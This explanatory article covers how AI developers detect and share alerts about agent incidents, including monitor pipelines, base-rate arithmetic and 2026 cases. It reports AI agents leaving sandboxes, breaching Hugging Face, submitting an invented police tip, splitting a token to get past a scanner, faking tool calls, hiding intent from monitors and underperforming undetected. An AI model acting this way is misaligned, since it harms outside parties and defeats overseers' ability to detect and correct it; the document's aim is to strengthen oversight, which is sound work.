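# Incident detection and alert sharing among AI developers

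## What is an AI incident, and what is an alert?

For companies that build artificial intelligence, incident detection means finding out that an AI system has caused harm, been misused, or acted outside its instructions. Alert sharing means warning people who can still do something about it, such as the owner of a server that the system broke into, or another company about to run the same test. Much of the practice comes from computer security, where the US standards agency NIST has published incident guidance since 1991, according to the timeline in Nelson (2026), *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. AI adds agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, according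 to a security company's co-founder writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He thinks the true number is above 80.

One of these cases illustrates most of the vocabulary. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications and that the department processed none of them.

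An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, a security breach or a serious breach of its limits. Legal definitions differ somewhat. The visa applications did almost no harm, but they count as an incident because the model left the practice environment it was supposed to stay in. A *near miss* is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. If a network filter had stopped the model from reaching the real website, that would have been a near miss. In safety engineering, a *hazard* is a condition that makes incidents possible, even when none occurs. The hazard here is that a model with open access to the web is working on a government form whose practice version sometimes does not load.

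Someone who counts only harmful events as incidents could defensibly call the visa applications near misses. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes its cases as having had "minimal real-world impact". The label matters less if someone records near misses as carefully as incidents. Hoefer argues for doing this because near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident shows what failed once.

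### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

On October 16, 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or testing AI agents. The agencies use "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would say AI, because an executive order directs federal agencies to use that term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. An "SI control incident" therefore need not involve anything superhuman, although the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents.

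A *control incident* happens when one or more agents, without instruction, do something significant that undermines a limit their operator set, according to the definition reproduced in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The limit can be a policy, technical control or security measure, explicit or implicit, that either sets the bounds of the task or keeps humans able to oversee the agent. An agent can cause a control incident without hacking, for example by making an unauthorised payment or contacting outsiders without permission. The event counts even if it harms nobody outside the company.

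A *cybersecurity incident* targets a computer system or the information on it, whereas a control incident originates with an AI system. Government planning for AI incidents used to start from the cybersecurity kind. An earlier CISA exercise, which SecurityWeek described, concerned events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of systems connected with it. An incident can be both kinds, as when a runaway agent breaks into somebody else's computer.

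The key word in the new definition is "uninstructed". An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. In *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text where an agent will read it, such as on a web page or in an email, hoping the agent will follow it as a command. The guidance counts such text as an instruction, so an agent that obeys it has not taken an uninstructed action. The guidance treats a model with a deliberately planted backdoor in the same way.

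The rule is reasonable because the two kinds of incident need different fixes. An agent tricked by an outsider needs better defences against outsiders, while an agent that departs from its task unprompted points to a problem in its training or in the limits placed on it. But the rule makes the label depend on the cause, which is often the last thing investigators learn. If an agent emails a customer file to an unknown address, its operator can see the email at once but may need days to work out whether instructions planted in a web page caused it.

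The TechRadar piece calls the exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot. Its writer has an interest in saying so, since his company sells security services to potential victims, but the criticism is reasonable because the label makes no difference to the customers listed in the file. Still, an event that falls outside the definition of a control incident can be a cybersecurity incident, in which case the duties for cybersecurity incidents still apply.

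Three further examples put the distinction under some strain.

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Because the user asked for the result, it is not a control incident, however alarming the output. If the user then follows the model's advice and breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital has had a cybersecurity incident. If the model only gives instructions for something dangerous, neither label fits well, and "misuse" is the better word. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering a two-part update of its main incident-response guide. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

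*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring. Theft of the weights by an outsider is a cybersecurity incident, because the model has done nothing. It becomes an AI incident if an agent copies its own weights to an outside server without instruction. The October guidance says operators should watch two channels with particular care, the copying of weights and the running of a model where nobody monitors it.

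An agent that leaves its test environment is harder to classify than it sounds. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. For the owners of those systems, these were plainly cybersecurity incidents, but it is less clear whether they were also control incidents. There is a fair argument that the models did as instructed, since they had been told to attack and that they were in an offline simulation. But their instructions covered only the test targets, the definition of a control incident includes implicit limits, and the agencies' examples of control incidents include exploiting a weakness introduced by human error.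 Anthropic later found that Claude had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. If that finding holds up, these seem to be control incidents, with the misconfiguration as a second cause.

### Sharing, reporting, response, and where an alert fits

A company can share what it knows about an incident in several ways, and people often use the names for these interchangeably. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, tries to distinguish them. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The table follows the brief's comparison.

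| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Many directions | One way, usually from industry to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Shared learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
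| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

*Information sharing* is mostly voluntary and depends on trust. For example, a developer that finds a new jailbreak technique tells its competitors and expects them to do the same. *Incident reporting* means formally notifying an authority about a specific event that meets a *reporting threshold*, the criteria for when a report is due. *Incident response* is the work of stopping the damage and recovering from it.

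The Forum keeps the three apart because each can interfere with the others. If telling a competitor about a weakness obliges a company to file a government report, the company will tell its competitors less. One remedy is a *safe harbour*, a legal protection that limits how others can use a report against the party that made it. The Forum also warns that very broad thresholds would overwhelm authorities with trivial reports, and it would leave near misses mostly to voluntary channels. Its members would have to write the reports, so they probably favour narrow thresholds, but a flood of trivial reports would still be a problem. GovAI, an AI governance think tank that Hoefer cites, instead recommends extending reporting regimes to near misses. The October guidance asks companies to report near misses to NIST and the NSA voluntarily.

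An *alert* is a fast and possibly unconfirmed warning to someone who can act on it. It has no column of its own in the Forum's comparison. Like a report, it starts from a particular event or threat, but it has the urgency of incident response. It can be sent in any direction, including to an affected company, a competitor or a government. It can also be very short. For example, "one of our agents logged in to your server on these two dates, please change this password" is a complete alert. A report on the same event would have to explain how the agent got the password, which may take weeks. The Forum cautions that reporting deadlines which assume a finished analysis of causes will produce premature and unreliable reports, which is a good reason to send the alert first and the report later.

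When an alert is sent quickly, the recipient may act before anyone has checked the warning. In June 2026 the White House restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over a reported jailbreak. In a statement quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, Anthropic objected that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow technique. It added that the demonstration it reviewed had found a small number of minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. This account comes from the company whose models were restricted. But if senders stated how sure they were and what they had and hadn't verified, recipients would at least have a basis for a measured reaction.

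### From event to repair

The standard model of incident handling in computer security has four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services lists these phases in an abstract for the workshop that NIST (2026) held in May, and says each needs rethinking when a model or an agent is under attack. A finer sequence is more useful for establishing who knew what and when: event, discovery, classification, notification, investigation and repair.

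In another of Anthropic's cases from October, the *event* occurred on July 18. A Claude model under test came upon a web page asking for tips about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia. It invented a tip and submitted it to the police, whose spam filter caught it.

*Discovery* happens when the responsible developer learns of the event. A *monitor*, a program (often itself an AI model) that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions, may flag something suspicious. Someone may also notice the event while reading old *traces*, the stored records of an agent's prompts, reasoning text, tool calls and results, or someone may phone to complain. *Classification* means deciding what kind of event it was, how serious it was, and whether it crosses a reporting threshold. *Notification* means telling others, whether by alert or by formal report. *Investigation* establishes the causes, and *repair*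 removes them. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the repair in this instance was to cut live web access for Anthropic's internal evaluations.

Real cases do not keep to this order. A company that finds an agent loose on someone else's network should shut the agent down before it debates the right category, and an investigation can overturn the classification that set it going. The October guidance treats reporting as something that runs through the whole process. The chain is still handy for measuring delay, because its first links mark off two intervals:

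- **Detection lag** is the time from the event to its discovery by the responsible developer.
- **Notification lag** is the time from discovery to telling a given recipient.

The Philadelphia tip went unnoticed for 72 days, until September 28. The police heard about it on October 7, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). The notification lag was therefore nine days, and the police heard 81 days after the tip was submitted. Each recipient has its own notification lag. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI development, learned the details of Anthropic's cases on October 9, according to its statement in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

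The two lags need different fixes. A long detection lag means that the monitoring was poor or that nobody was looking. A long notification lag means that a company knew about the incident and did not report it, perhaps because the company or its lawyers were still checking facts. Published figures often combine the two. For example, the TechRadar piece says that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, but readers can't tell from that number alone how much of that time passed before OpenAI knew about the breach.

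### The parties to an incident

The *developer* builds and trains the model, and the *deployer* puts it to use, as a bank does when it runs an agent on its customers' accounts. In the October guidance, the "operator" is whoever set the agent's limits, which can be either of them. Other companies, such as cloud providers and resellers, often stand between the two, and it isn't always clear which of them must pass a warning along. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop wanted contracts to spell this out.

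An *affected third party*, such as the Philadelphia police, never chose to use the system. An *evaluator* tests models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and may be running the agent during an incident or investigating afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet while the institute was testing it. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to transcripts and staff for an investigation after the cybersecurity incidents. A *regulator* receives formal reports and may have the power to demand them.

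These parties hold different pieces of the evidence. The developer or deployer usually has the trace, which records what the agent tried to do and the reasoning it wrote down. The third party has only its own server logs, in which an agent's visit may look like any other visitor's. But as the TechRadar piece points out, the receiving system writes those logs, so they do not depend on the agent's account of itself. The trace contains far more information, but the company that holds it often also built the agent. If that company also builds, runs or interprets the monitor that reads the trace, the arrangement is *self-monitoring*.

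## How does a developer detect an incident?

A developer's agents produce far more traces than people can read, so detecting incidents largely means choosing which traces to examine closely. Some methods select traces while the model is still working, and others start weeks later from a complaint or a newspaper article.

### Classifiers and linked accounts

The simplest check is a *classifier*, a program that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless. A developer can run one on the user's prompt, the model's answer, or both. Checking the prompt alone lets the developer stop a request before the model answers, but many dangerous questions look like homework questions. Checking the answer as well catches more of these, though a user can still split a dangerous project into harmless-looking pieces.

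Large language models are good classifiers but expensive to run on every message. Developers have therefore turned to *activations*, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. An *activation probe* is a very small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The model computes them anyway, so the probe adds little cost. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, compares two misuse filters, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind, that start with a probe and pass suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's probes cover every layer of the model, judge the prompt and answer together, and target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's probe uses one middle layer, judges only the prompt, and targets hacking, which the digest describes as the harder problem. Existing jailbreaks still get past every method Google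 DeepMind tested more than 1% of the time, so an attacker who can make a hundred separate attempts at those odds will probably succeed.

Misuse can also be spread across several accounts. A fraudster might use one account to write letters to victims and another to build a fake bank website. Investigators look for what the accounts have in common, such as a payment card, a network address or a prompt copied word for word, so a flag on one account can lead them to the rest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related automated method, called "safety context", which combines safety signals from several conversations. OpenAI tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence, where the user's intent is typically unclear from a single message.

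A developer needs a first flagged account before it can link others to it, and a group that keeps its payment cards and networks separate leaves little to link. Linking accounts also doesn't help when an honest user's agent misbehaves.

### Monitors that read reasoning and actions

Developers use a second model to check what an agent wrote and did for misbehavior. Many current models write working text, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that models often openly state a plan to cheat in this text, with phrases like "Let's hack", before they subvert a coding test. A second language model could flag the cheating from this text. Without it, a person might have to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code.

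The same work found that when OpenAI penalised models for "bad thoughts" in the chain of thought, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. OpenAI therefore recommended against strong training pressure on the chain of thought. The obvious response to detecting bad behaviour is to train it away, but doing so can make the detector stop working.

A monitor can also examine a model's actions. Many safety controls judge each action separately, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) explains why this failed for a model that could work alone for days. In one task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked its first attempt because it contained an access token, so the model rearranged its commands to split up the token. Each step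 could look acceptable by itself, but the model had explained in its comments and reasoning that it was getting around the scanner, so anyone reading the whole sequence would almost certainly have noticed.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that reads the *trajectory*, the whole sequence of actions so far. When the monitor finds signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. The user probably knows the task better than anyone, which helps in spotting false alarms, but also wants the task finished.

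To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions but gives no percentage, and it judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, so its low rating may partly reflect luck. The replay is also a rough test, since a model does not always repeat the same actions when someone reruns a session.

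### Network and access alarms

Network and access alarms use records of connections, logins and file transfers, which the agent does not write. If a training environment should have no internet access, any connection to an outside server is grounds for an alarm, whatever the agent's reasoning. Security teams also plant decoy passwords that no legitimate program uses, so any attempt to log in with one is suspicious.

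These alarms work well for simple rules, but badly when the agent is allowed to do the kind of thing that went wrong. The Claude model that filed visa applications had web access, and submitting a form looks like ordinary browsing in network traffic. A log can record that the agent contacted a government website without recording that it was supposed to use a practice copy.

### Searching old traces

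Developers can search stored traces for incidents that all their real-time monitors missed. For example, a company that finds one agent submitting forms on a live website can search months of earlier traces for other cases. Such a search finds incidents only after a delay, and it works only if the company kept the traces and someone knew what to search for.

Some developers also review a random sample of traffic. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), an article in a Spanish-language technology publication, reports that Anthropic reviews part of its internal traffic only by sampling, at a rate of 0.2%. The incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations occurred in that part of the traffic. If the sampling picks traces at random, an incident that left ten traces has about a 2% chance of appearing in the sample, and it would need to leave about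 350 to have an even chance. Sampling at this rate will therefore rarely find uncommon problems, though it can measure common ones.

Developers can also look for evidence in ordinary conversations. OpenAI describes using reasoning models to search real conversations for signs, which users sometimes give unconsciously, that the model did not help them. This method can find failures that nobody thought to test for, even when the user hasn't noticed a problem. It probably works less well when the agent broke a rule and got the user exactly what they wanted. It also has little evidence to use when the harm falls on somebody outside the conversation.

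### Tips and incident databases

Users, staff and people outside the conversation can report incidents to the developer. An engineer may notice an odd process on a server, or a website owner may find unexplained logins. These reports are valuable because they can reveal incidents where the developer has no monitor. But the person has to notice the event, recognise it as a problem, and work out which company to contact. For example, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a tip it had invented, but their spam filter caught it, so they had little chance to complain.

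Even a public incident may produce no complaint. OpenAI's long-running model once got around its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted its results on a public GitHub page for a programming benchmark, although its instructions were to post them only to Slack. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but it looked like a good contribution to outsiders, and several other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries.

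Public incident databases collect cases that have already come to light. The AI Incident Database takes submissions and builds its entries largely from news reports. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that automatically identifies incidents in news articles. A developer can search these sources for harms involving its own product that nobody reported to it, or for a competitor's failure that its own system might repeat.

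Public incident databases are a slow way to detect incidents, because in most cases a journalist has to find the story first. They also over-represent famous companies and newsworthy harms. An agent that breaks out of a test environment and does no visible damage will not appear unless the developer or a victim discloses it. A rise in the number of entries may also reflect more press interest rather than more incidents.

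### Why one monitor is not enough

When bad runs are rare, most of an automated monitor's alerts can be false alarms even if the monitor is accurate, as happens in medical screening for rare diseases. Suppose a developer runs its agents a million times a day and 10 of those runs are bad. A monitor that catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones will catch 9 bad runs and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real.

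If p is the share of runs that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false-flag rate, the share of alerts that are real is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). When p is tiny, f matters far more than d. In this example, a perfect detection rate would add one true alert a day, while halving the false-flag rate would remove 500 false ones. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing the original monitor's alerts would take about 21 people working full time, and nearly all the runs they reviewed would be harmless.

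In this example, a more careful reviewer model then checks every run the monitor flags. It catches 90% of the bad runs among them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Bad runs | Harmless runs | Share that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by the reviewer model as well | about 8 | about 10 | about 45% |

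One person can read 18 alerts in a morning. The tradeoff is that the system as a whole now catches 81% of bad runs instead of 90%.

The last row assumes that the two stages make independent errors. The harmless runs that the monitor wrongly flagged are no more likely than other harmless runs to be wrongly flagged by the reviewer model, and the reviewer model still catches 90% of the bad runs that the monitor caught. Under this assumption, the reviewer model cuts 1,000 false alerts to 10. The assumption is optimistic, because whatever made those 1,000 runs look suspicious to the monitor may also make them look suspicious to the reviewer model. For example, many of them might be authorised security tests, full of the commands that a real attack would use. If the reviewer model wrongly flags 20% of them, 200 false alerts remain beside the 8 true ones, and only about 4% of alerts are real. If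 it always agrees with the monitor, it removes no false alerts at all.

Agreement between the stages does no harm when the runs are bad, because a reviewer model that recognised everything the monitor recognised would pass on all 9 true alerts. But it would never receive the tenth bad run, which the monitor missed. To catch that run, the developer needs a further check on unflagged traffic, and the check's independence from the monitor again matters. Two independent monitors that each read everything and catch 90% of bad runs would together miss 1%, while two with identical weaknesses would still miss 10%. Shared weaknesses are a particular worry if both monitors are versions of the same model.

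A developer can make the stages more independent by giving each one different evidence. Two models that read the same reasoning text can both be misled by the same explanation, but a network log may contradict it.

The calculation is per run, but one incident can include many runs. If a badly configured test produces 500 bad runs, the developer only has to catch one of them to discover the problem. So the detection rate may be higher for large incidents than for single runs, unless the bad runs all look harmless in the same way.

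### A pipeline in practice

OpenAI has published the fullest account of a tiered system. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described an early version in August. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on October 29, divides the system into four automated layers, with people at the end:

1. Activation probes check the model's internal activity at every token, which is a word or part of a word, that it produces. OpenAI tuned them to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms in return. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also passes on a random 5% of the traffic that they do not flag.
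2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports.
3. An investigative agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the agent's full history, check what an evaluation was for, and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI uses one version to look for security problems that need intervention and another to look for behaviour worth studying.
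4. For sensitive workloads, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other system records before deciding whether to alert a person.
5. People respond. Under the August rules, a likely violation of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

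The tuning of the probes makes sense given the arithmetic above. Later stages can remove a false alarm, but a bad run that the probes miss reaches those stages only if it falls in the 5% sample. The comparison with network logs is the step most likely to make errors independent, because it uses evidence from outside the transcript.

Some traffic goes straight to the reviewer model without passing through the probes. NDTV Profit reports that this includes OpenAI's most advanced runs of *reinforcement learning* (training by trial and error against a score) and all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer model checks this traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. Because a turn can be very long, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

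The 30-minute rule for people requires whoever wants to keep a run going to justify it. This can work only if false alarms of the highest priority are rare. At 1,000 a day, as in the earlier example, one would arrive about every minute and a half. The system is also expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, though this varies widely between workloads.

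OpenAI offers two pieces of evidence that the system works. In September, a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured network service. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July, when its agents left their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the replay, the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

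The September case is better evidence than the replay because the system caught something real while it was happening. The replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring in response to the replayed incident, so the replay should be one of the easiest tests for the system to pass.

### What developers monitor

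A monitor can detect incidents only in the traffic it covers. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the highest-risk work. The incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations. Diario TI reports that the company had no active monitors for misaligned behaviour in those evaluations.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the company says it monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every setting in which the model has tools. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most workloads of models it ranks above the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it also monitors all external use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated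 November 18, says that monitoring overall covers "most" internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools.

A developer's monitoring may miss some of the traffic it is meant to cover. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, tested the earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring system between July 21 and August 11. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, according to Diario TI. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults. Even when a monitor reads the traffic, people may not learn of a problem promptly. Outside frontier training, OpenAI's alerts to human responders operate only during working hours, and the company has switched them off for internal Codex traffic.

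Anthropic relies more on review after the event. Its August 2026 risk report, as summarised by Diario TI, uses data up to July 15 and describes an automated system that examines transcripts of internal use after the work is done. The monitoring models are weaker than the models they monitor. A separate monitor searches training data for *reward hacking*, where a model gets a high score without doing what its developer intended. Anthropic says it does not train its models against this monitor, which is consistent with OpenAI's 2025 finding that models can learn to hide their intent.

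Anthropic also says most high-risk internal use happens where its monitors can read it, but gives no percentages. METR reviewed the report in October, pointed to areas with reduced coverage, and concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards. An after-the-fact system with slow human review can reveal what happened but is unlikely to stop it.

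Google DeepMind has also published an account of how it supervises its internal agents. Diario TI says that all three companies use layered systems that depend on reading the models' reasoning, and that the companies consider this source fragile.

Developers' figures on monitoring are hard to compare. One company gives a sampling rate and another gives the share of computing power it uses for monitoring, but neither figure measures how many incidents go undetected. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that there is no standard procedure for reporting on models that developers use internally. They want developers to disclose their monitoring techniques, how they stress-tested them, and how their models score on tests of how easy they are to monitor. Because details could help an attacker or a misaligned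 model avoid the monitors, they recommend publishing only summaries and giving the rest to regulators and trusted outsiders.

### When reasoning becomes harder to read

OpenAI defines *monitorability* as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

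When OpenAI released Astra, it said the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, which calls this a "substantial decrease". According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

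OpenAI adds that its findings come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. Its other tests suggest that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol. This is part of the evidence that Astra behaves better, but it supports that conclusion only if the monitors can read both models equally well. If Astra reveals less in its reasoning, a monitor that relies on that reasoning will flag it less often even if it behaves no better. Tests that check a model's actions directly can help show whether Astra behaves better or only reveals less.

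Those tests can mislead, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better or worse than it would in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how someone will grade or monitor them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

OpenAI tracks misalignment flags throughout reinforcement learning and uses them to help decide whether to continue or modify a run. If the number of flags falls during training, someone has to find out whether the model has improved or its misalignment has only become harder to detect. They cannot determine this from the chain of thought alone, and OpenAI accepts that it needs other ways to audit its models.

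## How were the incidents of 2026 found, and how long did it take?

Hugging Face noticed a break-in to its systems about a week before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic discovered its best-documented cases itself, but weeks or months late. Most of the outsiders whose systems were involved noticed nothing.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had tried to cut them off from the internet. They could still reach Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces how agents turned this server into a message board in May, and later that month into a way onto the internet. OpenAI's staff had at least three opportunities to stop this before the breach:

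- **May 26.** Around the time that agents first got onto the internet through the server, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw "instances of disallowed internet access".
- **June 27.** A security tool raised an alarm because something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
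- **July 5.** The agents' heavy traffic had made the package server crash. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, which they had first done on June 26. OpenAI rebuilt the server and told its maker, JFrog, about the vulnerability the next day.

OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. Six minutes after midnight UTC that night, agents reached a public website by another route.

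Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. The failure to act is more worrying, because better monitors would not fix it. On June 27 the alarm worked and the responders found the right cause, but they let the run continue. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not appreciate the significance of the message board. The faster alerts in OpenAI's replay of the incident would help only if the people receiving them acted. OpenAI's newer 30-minute rule for responders addresses this problem more directly.

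According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face dates the intruder's first action to 02:28 UTC on July 9 and its last to 14:14 on July 13, after the security team had cut off network access. OpenAI dates the compromise itself to July 11, when an agent first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company uses a language model to sort through its security records, and that it recognised the break-in from several signals that fit together. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's postmortem, told Fortune (2026) that the intruding agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, so an alarm triggered only by damage might not have gone off. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious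 signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that some of the early signals may have gone unread for some time.

Hugging Face published its disclosure on July 16. By then it had informed law enforcement, but it did not know who the attacker was or which model the attacker had used. OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (The timeline that OpenAI presented earlier puts this contact on July 16, as summarised by Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.)

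OpenAI found out because agents also attacked OpenAI. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the attack on its own infrastructure contributed nothing to the attack on Hugging Face, so the discovery involved some luck. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after July 13, this alarm would not have gone off.

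On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the same account and the name of OpenAI's package server, which showed that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, five days after Hugging Face disclosed it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

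It is unclear when Hugging Face first found the server name. If it had the name by July 16 and had passed it to other AI companies, OpenAI might have recognised its own server several days sooner. Hugging Face had some reason to be cautious, since an ordinary attacker would not have phoned to offer help, and publishing such details also reveals to an attacker what the investigators know.

How long detection took depends on what counts as discovery. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face 11 days after the first action against the company. But someone at OpenAI had seen agents getting onto the internet on or around May 26, six weeks before the attack began. An employee who sees a strange event may not recognize it as an incident, and in a large company the people who would may never hear about it. So it is useful to record both when anyone in the company first saw the problem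 and when the people responsible for incidents understood it.

The agents also used an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and broke into a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI's report does not give the dates on which OpenAI notified these parties, and it does not mention notifying any government.

Three researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days to produce METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They confirmed that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 took part in the attack, but OpenAI's own investigation was outside their remit. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the dates on which its staff noticed things.

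The traces also need to be read with some care, because the agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and looked for ways to falsify them. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successfully faked tool calls, all on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its graders and monitors read. Both statements could be true if they concern different copies of the record. Hugging Face's own log of more than 17,000 events provides a separate check on what happened on its systems, but not inside OpenAI.

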